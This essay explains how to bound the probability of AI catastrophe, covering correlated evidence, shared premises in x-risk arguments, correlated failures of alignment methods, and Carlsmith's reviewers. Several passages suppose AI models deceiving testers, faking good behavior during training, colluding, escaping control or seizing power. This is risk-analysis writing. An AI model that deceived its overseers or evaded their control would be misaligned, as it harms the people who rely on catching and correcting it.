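The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. His 1981 chapter *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* compares a chain of steps, all of which must be right, with separate arguments for the same result. If each step or argument has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a chain of m steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, while m separate arguments all fail with probability pᵐ. With a 10% chance of error in each, a five-step chain succeeds 59% of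 the time, and five separate arguments all fail once in 100,000 times. Wimsatt warns that robustness can be illusory when scientists wrongly assume independence.

Several pieces of evidence can agree because they share a flaw. Biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found a structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, and in several species, but it turned out to be a product of the way they prepared their samples. A shared weakness doesn't make a conclusion false, however. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that the substance that can transform one type of bacteria into another is DNA. Critics replied that all six came from the same purified material, which could have contained up to 5% protein without anyone detecting it. The critics were right about the shared weakness, but the substance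 was DNA.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of independence is necessary. Many ask for methods that use different equipment or theories, but Stegenga and Menon's murder case shows that this isn't enough, because its hair and blood tests have almost nothing in common and still lack the necessary independence. Wimsatt, like Bovens and Hartmann, asks for independent reliability, so learning that one method has misled us shouldn't change our confidence in the others.

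In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach objects that good science often fails this test. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. These experiments had so much in common that one flaw could have spoiled them all. They were still useful because each one ruled out a different explanation, such as the unusual shape of the first plant's pollen or a vital force in living matter. In Schupbach's account, new evidence adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier evidence did not.

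Evidence is rarely independent given that a hypothesis is false, because there are usually several ways for it to be false, and one of them may predict all the evidence. Suppose that in a world heading for catastrophe, each AI company independently has an 80% chance of finding that its model deceives testers. A world that avoids catastrophe is equally likely to be one where deception is rare, with a 10% chance per company, or one where it is just as common but people always catch it in time. One company's finding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8. Multiplying the ratios for two companies gives 3.2, but the correct ratio is 0.64/0.325, or just under 2. More companies finding deception can never raise it above 2. Their reports provide no evidence about whether people will catch the deception in time, so one good test of that would be more informative than a hundred further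 reports.

People can also create agreement by adjusting their methods. Soler studied an experiment from the early 1970s at the physics laboratory CERN, in which three ways of estimating a source of error gave different results at first. The results agreed closely enough only after the physicists did further work, some of which relied on judgment. The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions of his argument is weak evidence for a similar reason.

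### Five arguments for one conclusion

Suppose a forecaster has five valid arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070, and gives each a 20% chance of being sound, that is, of having all true premises. If even one argument is sound, the conclusion is true, so the probability that at least one is sound is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose that five arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now suppose that all five rely on the same premise, which has a 40% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each argument independently has a 50% chance of being sound. Each argument still has a 20% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 39%.

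Suppose five arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound. If the forecaster doesn't know how the arguments depend on one another, the Fréchet bounds allow the probability that at least one is sound to be anything from 20% to 100%. It is 20% if the arguments are either all sound or all unsound, and 100% if it is certain that exactly one of them is sound.

| Chance that at least one is sound | One argument | Five arguments | Ten arguments |
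|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| Shared premise at 40% | 20% | 39% | just under 40% |
| Dependence unknown | 20% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% |

When the arguments share a premise, doubling their number from five to ten raises the chance that at least one is sound by about one percentage point. Evidence about the premise matters far more. If the premise turned out to be true, the chance that at least one of the five arguments is sound would rise to 97%, and if it turned out to be false, all five would fail. Even learning that one argument is unsound, without knowing why, should reduce the chance that each of the others is sound from 20% to 12.5%, because the shared premise may be false.

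### Premises that arguments about AI share

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* collects the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe. It warns that the scenarios and evidence in these arguments are often not independent of each other. The table summarizes the ten arguments and marks two premises that several of them might share. One is that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The other is that AI will have a decisive advantage, meaning that people could not stop it if they tried. Some of the classifications are debatable.

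| Argument | Needs goal-directed AI? | Needs a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI agents with bad goals gain the power to achieve them | Yes | Yes |
| AI dominates people as people dominate other animals | Probably | Yes |
| People leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better | No | Partly |
| AI changes the world too fast for people to control events | No | No |
| AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | No | No |
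| AI makes dangerous technologies arrive sooner and spread further | No | No |
| Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work, so their mistakes could be catastrophic | No | Partly |
| AI makes destructive competition more intense | No | No |
| AI will have very large effects, which generally bring large risks | No | No |
| Experts give catastrophe a substantial probability | Depends on their reasons | Depends on their reasons |

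If AI does not pursue goals, the top argument fails, and the comparison with other animals probably does too. If AI does not gain a decisive advantage, both fail and two others get weaker, but the rest still hold.

But some of the surviving arguments are vague. AI Impacts points out that electricity has also had very large effects, and nobody considers electricity companies a threat to human existence. A forecaster might therefore still base most of their estimate on the two arguments that are easiest to defeat together. Nearly all ten arguments also assume that AI will become much more powerful than it is now, so a technical plateau, one of the survival stories, would weaken them.

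Commenters on a LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* disagreed about whether expert opinion belongs on the list. One pointed out that the experts were persuaded by other arguments, not by "experts think this". Someone who has already counted those arguments and then adds expert opinion at full strength is counting them twice. Another commenter opposed asking readers for a likelihood ratio for each argument, because the ratios are not conditionally independent.

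The arguments against catastrophe also share premises. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarizes the usual case for catastrophe in three steps: superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed, its goals will probably be disastrous for people, and it will be able to take control of the future. Some of the objections concern the goals:

- AI might pursue goals only in a limited way. A system that helps to make Walmart profitable need not try to seize the world's resources for that purpose.
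- Its goals might be close enough to human ones. AI learned from examples what faces look like, without leaving out noses, and might learn human values equally well.
- It might care only about the near future, in which case it would have little reason to accumulate power.

Others concern its power:

- People owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age could achieve very little.
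- People who use AI as a tool might keep up with AI that acts on its own.
- Employers might avoid giving important work to AI if they can't verify what it wants.
- Some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do.

The objections about power work best if AI's advantage over people is modest. Grace says this explicitly about trust, noting that employers will accept some risk if AI is much better at the job. If AI gains a decisive advantage, all four of these objections fail together, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as four independent chances of survival. The objections about goals could still hold, though Grace acknowledges that AI that hides its real goals during training would undermine the comparison with faces.

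Arguments on opposite sides also limit one another. Five independent arguments for catastrophe at 20% each would make its probability at least 67%, and five such arguments for survival would make the probability of survival at least 67% too. These probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so a forecaster who accepts both sets has overestimated either the arguments or their independence.

In MIRI's list of ten reasons for expecting ruin, Rob Bensinger considers the objection that one unnoticed error could affect many arguments at once. He replies that the core concern is simple enough to fit in a tweet: AI will be far better than people at science, and nobody knows how to give it the intended goals. A simple argument is easier to check for errors. But if most of the ten reasons support parts of this one argument, having ten of them strengthens the case less than it seems to.

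Bensinger also quotes an exchange in which Aryeh Englander asks Yudkowsky why the many optimistic views of AI don't make him less confident of disaster. Yudkowsky compares the optimists to people with different theories about why the first flying machine will fly easily. If they have all missed a basic obstacle, more optimists won't make the machine fly. Englander replies that being nearly certain of failure requires being very sure about the obstacle. The arithmetic supports both points. If there is a 60% chance of an obstacle that defeats every theory, no number of theories can raise the chance of flight above 40%. But someone who isn't sure about the obstacle can't put the chance of flight near zero just because the theories might share a flaw.

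### One long chain or many weak considerations

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways to reach a decision. In sequence thinking, someone builds a single model of the problem, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. Carlsmith's six-premise argument has this form. In cluster thinking, someone looks at the problem from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against one another. An uncertain perspective gets little weight, however extreme its conclusion.

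Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, because one bad guess can ruin a long chain. For example, the economist Robin Hanson gave ten conditions for cryonics to be worthwhile and put each between 50% and 80%. If one of them should have been 0.001%, or if Hanson overlooked a condition that improbable, his overall estimate is too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Karnofsky also notes that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let an uncertain one dominate.

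He still values sequence thinking because it makes assumptions visible and can lead to conclusions that common sense would reject. Cluster thinking tends to favor normality, since "the world will go on much as before" is one of the perspectives it weighs. This protects people from clever but mistaken arguments, but it would also make them slow to recognize a real danger with no precedent.

Many weak considerations can make a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and finds five considerations, each twice as likely to arise if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they are conditionally independent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 32:99, a probability of about 24%. If all five are versions of one consideration, the probability rises only to about 2%.

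Cluster thinking doesn't produce a bound by itself. Karnofsky says it often leads to a decision without settling what the person believes about each question. Someone could conclude from several perspectives that governments should spend more on AI safety without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### Whether safety methods fail together

When no single safeguard is reliable enough, engineers use several, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether this approach could work for AI. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail in only one case in ten billion. If they always failed together, all ten would fail 10% of the time, no better than one method alone.

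Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Safety costs more than developers will pay.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities suddenly jump.
- AI learns early in training to fake good behavior.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes AI behave badly in general.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
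- AI applies its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each method.

| Method | Could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | 5 | 0 |
| Training on ratings by another AI | 6 | 0 |
| Training a stronger AI on a weaker supervisor's judgments | 6 | 0 |
| Having AIs debate in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
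| Changing the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Building "Scientist AI", which answers questions but has no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Having people divide tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then training a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |

The three methods at the top are cheap and fit the way companies already train AI, but every condition that could defeat training on human ratings could also defeat the other two. The two at the bottom have fewer weaknesses, though cost is one of them. Debate and changes to internal representations are the most promising pair, because only dangerous generalization could defeat both. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice for the most capable systems.

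Dung and Mai stress that their classification is tentative. For example, they list the method of dividing tasks in their table as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and other ways of limiting the harm from an AI with bad goals, and these could fail for different reasons.

They give no probabilities, but an invented example shows how much a shared weakness can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI learns early to fake good behavior, and that this defeats all three methods. If it doesn't learn this early, each method independently has a 12.5% chance of failing. Each method then has a 30% chance of failing overall. Multiplying 30% by itself three times gives a 2.7% chance that all three fail, but the correct figure is about 20%. A forecaster who used 2.7% when estimating the probability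 of the alignment story could end up with an upper bound on catastrophe that is far too low.

Adding a method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would reduce the 20% chance of failure to 6%. A method that fails only when AI fakes good behavior would leave the chance at 20%, even though that method is more reliable by itself. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritize methods with different weaknesses, even over methods that fail less often.

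### Agreement among 241 language models

The 241 language model estimates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* had a median of 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. If the estimates were independent and unbiased, their average would probably be within about half a percentage point of the truth.

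Julian Kauk, who ran the study, warns that the answers are "not independent judgments". The models probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and their developers trained them in similar ways. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

The loss from this kind of dependence can be very large. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of c, their average is only as accurate as the average of

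n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent estimates. If all they do is repeat published figures, they would answer about 10% whether the real risk was 1% or 50%. The likelihood ratio of their answers would then be close to one, and a person who already knew the published figures would learn nothing from them.

Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% for those that cost $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their estimates may be more accurate, but their training may also differ in other ways. Estimates from models released since March 2026 were closer together than those from older models. The newer estimates could be converging on the truth, or the newer models could share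 more training data.

Asking another hundred models wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict more answers near 10%. Kauk suggests checking whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If the answers stayed the same, the models could not simply be copying the numbers, although they might still have learned the same arguments from the same books.

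## Combining the bounds and allowing for mistaken arguments

Routes to catastrophe give a lower bound on its probability, and survival stories give an upper bound. Dung recommends combining the two bounds, so that a forecaster can narrow the range by thinking of more routes or more ways to survive.

Both lists can consist of specific scenarios, which Dung thinks are easier to judge than premises general enough to cover everything. He also likes that the combination gives optimists a share of the burden of proof. They can't treat survival as the default and wait for pessimists to prove otherwise, because a low upper bound requires good arguments for particular survival stories.

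### When the bounds cross

Calculating both bounds helps check the numbers. Suppose a forecaster divides one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability of 80%, which makes the lower bound 26%. The same forecaster then gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance of failing, which makes the upper bound 6.25%. None of the ten numbers looks strange by itself, but the lower bound is about four times the upper one. Either some of the numbers are wrong, or one of the survival stories doesn't guarantee survival.

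The check works only if both calculations are about the same event. Carlsmith's premises concern disempowerment by 2070, while the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues concern the destruction of humanity over thousands of years. Since people could lose political power without being destroyed in that sense, a forecaster could consistently assign a probability of 26% to disempowerment and 6% to destruction.

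Bounds that don't cross can still be wrong. A forecaster who badly underestimates how hard alignment is might get a range of 2% to 10% when the evidence supports 30%, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake. The bounds hold only if the probabilities used in them are right, or are too low in the lower bound and too high in the upper bound. A forecaster who can't decide whether a step on a route has a probability of 40% or 60% should therefore use 40% in the lower bound, and one who can't decide whether oversight has a 50% or a 70% chance of failing should use 70% in the upper bound.

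Leaving out a route is harmless in a lower bound but can ruin an upper one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale disaster from those that don't. The total probability is

P(disaster) × P(existential outcome given disaster) + P(existential outcome without disaster)

Suppose a forecaster gives such a disaster a 10% chance, and a 20% chance of an existential outcome if it happens, so the risk from disasters is 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any disaster, the total is 5%. A forecaster who stops at 2% is implicitly assuming that this gradual loss of control has no chance of happening. The 2% is a lower bound on the total risk, not an upper bound.

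### When the argument itself is wrong

Even cautious inputs don't help if the argument that connects them has a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of disaster itself, they use the formula

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

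Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a report calculates that some technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 10% if it does. The case where the report is sound then contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The total is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the second case. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

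The same doubts hardly change a moderate estimate. If the report had calculated a risk of 12%, the reader's total would be 11.98%. Doubts lower very high estimates, so people who are confident that a catastrophe will happen should also become less sure.

The formula also applies to arguments that a disaster is impossible, such as Bethe's about the atmosphere. For these, P(X|A) is zero, but the second term is unchanged. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a talk at Oxford in which Mangano, one of the two physicists who analyzed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the chance of a flaw matters far more than the calculated figure.

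Error rates in science and medicine give a rough idea of how often careful arguments contain serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone.

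Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists calculated that its risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the physicists had relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence. They repaired the argument and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

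The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. It usually isn't close to 100%, because a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make anything dangerous. A reasonable starting point is the probability the reader would have given X without the argument. That is practically zero for dropping a pencil, since nobody can think of a way for it to destroy the world. But people have thought of several ways advanced AI could, and many who study the subject give them a probability of a few percent or more.

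A second argument can reduce the total if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk when both fail is still 10%, the reader's total drops from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case from three arguments, each of which still applies if the one before it fails.

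Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the collider needed more analysis. They imagined a society willing to accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive then, the risk would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be under about 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low. This standard is demanding, and the physicists could reply that a flaw in one part of their case would not undermine the other parts, and that 0.15% is already a high estimate for a danger that requires several unlikely things to be true.

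The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper, as they acknowledge. Someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the report's figure of one in a million to about one in 10,000.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Ord and colleagues, its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as five to six. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout contaminated parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

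The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew how lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium, would behave, but they left a reaction involving the other form, lithium-7, out of their model. According to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It*, neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses.

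The designers had given a range, and the result was nearly twice its upper end. A range based on a model covers only the uncertainties that the model includes. Widening the designers' range somewhat for safety wouldn't have helped much, because nobody would have known how far to widen it without knowing about the missing reaction.

The laboratory's earlier argument about the atmosphere would have held despite a much larger mistake, because igniting the air would have taken a bomb at least 150 million times as large as the first one. An error that tripled the energy released would have made no practical difference. Upper bounds on AI risk have a far smaller margin, since overlooking a dependence between two safeguards is enough to double them.

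Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as an example of a mistake in a model. They distinguish this from mistakes in calculation, like the mix-up between metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, and from mistakes in the underlying theory, like Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin got this wrong because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay helps to heat the Earth.

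Work on AI risk already has examples of each kind of mistake: the wrong percentage in Cappelen and colleagues' paper, Barrett and Baum's confusion of OR with AND, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's theory of how much computing the brain does. Readers can find the first kind with a calculator, but exposing the last kind may take years of AI progress.

### Simulating uncertain inputs

Another way to allow for doubt is to replace each probability with a spread of values, as the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument does. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by the health economist Alex Bates, does the same with answers from a survey. The essay, also posted online under the name Froolow, was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker.

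Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to answer six questions. He told them to assume that artificial general intelligence had been invented, so he dropped Carlsmith's first premise. Five questions covered the remaining premises, and the sixth asked whether people would refrain from deliberately giving the AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI that had escaped control. When asked for that probability directly, the respondents gave 23.2% on average.

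The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiplied the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, but about one in twenty was 50% or more. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%.

Low products are common because a high answer can't offset a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise the product. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

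The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, an average that gives a lot of weight to very small values when most values are small. The median of the simulated risks was about 3%, and the ordinary mean was 9.65%. The mean is much higher because a minority of very dangerous simulated worlds raises it.

Commenters on a forum copy of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued that a probability used for decisions has to be the arithmetic mean. One imagined a game that is equally likely to be either of two kinds. Players win the first kind 1% of the time and the second 49%, so the overall chance of winning is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, playing earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of winning of about 9%, and anyone who used that figure would turn down a good bet.

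Another commenter used a lower bound to show that the total risk can't be 1.6%. Bates's own results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total.

Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread, and compared the situation to buying a house that a careless electrician may have wired. If he did, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year. Otherwise, the chance is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do, instead of preparing for an average house. Bates likewise recommends research into whether people could contain a hostile AI, since the answer accounted for much of the difference between the safe simulated worlds and the dangerous ones.

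That is a good reason to do the research, but the spread of simulated risks isn't a bound on the probability. A 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or of 9.9% or 10.1%, depending on which unknown facts the forecaster separates out, but the fair price of a bet is the same either way.

The simulation also combines one person's answer to the first question with other people's answers to the rest, as if the answers were unrelated. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the answers are related. Keeping each person's six answers together and averaging the products in the same way gave 2.3%. A few extreme respondents also had a large effect on the headline estimate, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% when the most extreme answers were left out.

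Varying the inputs also cannot correct a mistake in the structure. One commenter predicted that the same survey, if based on Soares's list of things that have to go right instead of Carlsmith's list of things that have to go wrong, would have produced a much higher but equally untrustworthy risk estimate. Another multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90% to show how much of the result comes from the structure alone. Such products average about 1.6%, even though the numbers contain no information about AI.

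Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only published model with the necessary probabilities, and that people who preferred a different structure should publish one. That was a fair challenge, but the only available model can still be incomplete. Repeating the multiplication 5,000 times with different numbers still gives only a lower bound.

### A range from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster wants to bound the probability that, by the end of 2070, AI systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. This leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI as a weapon. The numbers that follow are invented.

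The forecaster first considers two routes to catastrophe. In one, systems that seek power overcome people's attempts to stop them and take over. In the other, people more slowly lose control to systems they have come to depend on but whose goals differ from theirs. The lowest probabilities the forecaster finds credible are 5% for the takeover and 3% for the slower route. Some catastrophes might involve both routes, and the forecaster doesn't know how many. With those probabilities, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 8%, so only 5% is safe to use as a lower bound.

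A forecaster who defines the routes so that they can't overlap can add their probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this by separating takeovers by misaligned AI from takeovers by aligned AI that people can't correct. No takeover can be both, so the total probability of takeover is exactly the sum of the two.

For the upper bound, the forecaster adapts the four survival stories to the 2070 deadline and gives each the highest credible probability of failing.

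| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance of failing, given the earlier failures | All so far fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | 90% | 90% |
| A ban keeps anyone from building it | 80% | 72% |
| The systems' goals are harmless | 60% | 43.2% |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | 50% | 21.6% |

The range is 5% to 21.6%, and the bounds don't cross. The 16.6-percentage-point gap reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, including routes and survival stories missing from the lists.

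Now suppose the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the whole analysis is worthless. In that case, the risk could be anything from zero to 100%. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the new bounds are

- lower: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0% = 4%
- upper: 0.8 × 21.6% + 0.2 × 100% = 37.3%

The final range is therefore about 4% to 37%. The table shows how it changes with the amount of doubt.

| Chance that the analysis is worthless | Lower bound | Upper bound |
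|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 37.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 60.8% |

Doubt weakens the upper bound far more than the lower bound. The lower bound falls below 1% only if the forecaster thinks the analysis is more than 80% likely to be worthless. But a 1% chance that an analysis is worthless keeps its upper bound at 1% or more, however small the calculated risk. So a government that would relax only if the risk were clearly below 1% would need an argument that is more than 99% reliable, or a separate reason to think the risk is low even if the argument fails.

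Assuming nothing about the risk in the bad case is very cautious, and most people would rule out the extremes. If the forecaster would have put the risk between 1% and 50% without the analysis, 20% doubt about the analysis gives a range of 4.2% to 27.3%.

A forecaster can also doubt the two bounds by different amounts, since they come from different arguments. If they see a 10% chance that the argument for the lower bound is worthless and a 20% chance that the argument for the upper bound is, the range becomes 4.5% to 37.3%. Each doubt should count only once. If the forecaster has already lowered the 5% because the argument might be flawed, lowering it again for the same reason makes the range too wide.

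Harmless goals don't prevent misuse, so to include it the forecaster would have to add the highest credible probability of a catastrophe from misuse. If that is 4%, the upper bound rises from 21.6% to 25.6%, or to 40.5% after allowing for 20% doubt. The lower bound stays at 4%.

### Checking someone else's bound

A reader can test a published bound with the following questions:

- **Is it about one event?** Both ends of a range should have the same outcome, deadline and cause.
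- **Do the conditions do their job?** The steps behind a lower bound must together guarantee a catastrophe. For an upper bound, each safeguard must be enough to prevent every kind of catastrophe the bound covers.
- **Where do the probabilities come from?** Each should assume that the earlier steps or failures have happened. If the author multiplied as though the conditions were independent, there should be evidence for that, and otherwise the Fréchet bounds apply.
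- **Which way are the doubtful numbers likely to be wrong?** Guesses should be on the low side in a lower bound and on the high side in an upper one.
- **What kind of average is it?** A median or geometric mean from a simulation can be far below the probability that matters for decisions.
- **How much room is there for a flaw?** An upper bound smaller than the chance of a mistake in the argument needs a further reason to believe that the risk would be low anyway.
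- **Who has tried to break it?** Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

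## Checking how much the bounds narrow real estimates

Working out bounds might narrow the range one person considers possible, bring people who disagree closer together, or make their estimates more accurate. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. The language models' estimates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* are far closer together than those of human experts, but the models may have learned the same wrong number. Two people can also each narrow their range and still disagree, for example if one ends up between 1% and 2% and the other between 50% and 60%.

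### Carlsmith's reviewers

The best direct test comes from the reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited for Carlsmith's report, most of whom gave a probability for each of the argument's six premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their answers, along with the medians of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed the report later. The numbered columns are the premises: (1) APS systems are feasible by 2070, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) safe ones are much harder to build, (4) some seek power with a large impact, (5) nearly all humans permanently lose power, and (6) this is an existential catastrophe.

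| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
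| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| **Joseph Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
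| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |

Soares answered the version with three premises, so only one of his answers fits the table.

The reviewers' estimates run from 0.00002% to over 77%, which is most of the possible range. They disagreed this widely even though they shared the same six premises. However, they weren't a random sample, and the table has no estimates from before they read the argument, so it can't show whether they were even further apart then.

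The premises are more useful for finding out where people disagree. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, and Kokotajlo are the lowest and highest of the eight reviewers who answered all six questions, if we leave out Thorstad. Garfinkel's answers multiply to 0.4% and Kokotajlo's to 44%, a ratio of about 108. (Kokotajlo's 65% is a direct estimate, and such estimates tend to be higher than the products.) The ratio breaks down by premise:

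| Premise | Kokotajlo's answer divided by Garfinkel's |
|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2.6 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 1.1 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 5.0 |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 1.8 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 3.2 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 1.3 |

If Garfinkel and Kokotajlo agreed on premises 3 and 5, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about seven. Garfinkel thinks developers may find it easy in practice to select AI systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expects alignment to be difficult, and doubts that people will get a suitable warning or that they would respond well if they did.

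Other pairs disagree about different premises. The anonymous software engineer is slightly more pessimistic than Kokotajlo about premise 3 but gives premise 4 a probability of only 10%, because early accidents should teach developers to prevent worse ones. Research that settled the dispute between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo might do little to settle the one between Kokotajlo and the engineer.

### Two premises that look nearly settled

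Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, but by late 2026 his first two premises are close to being true.

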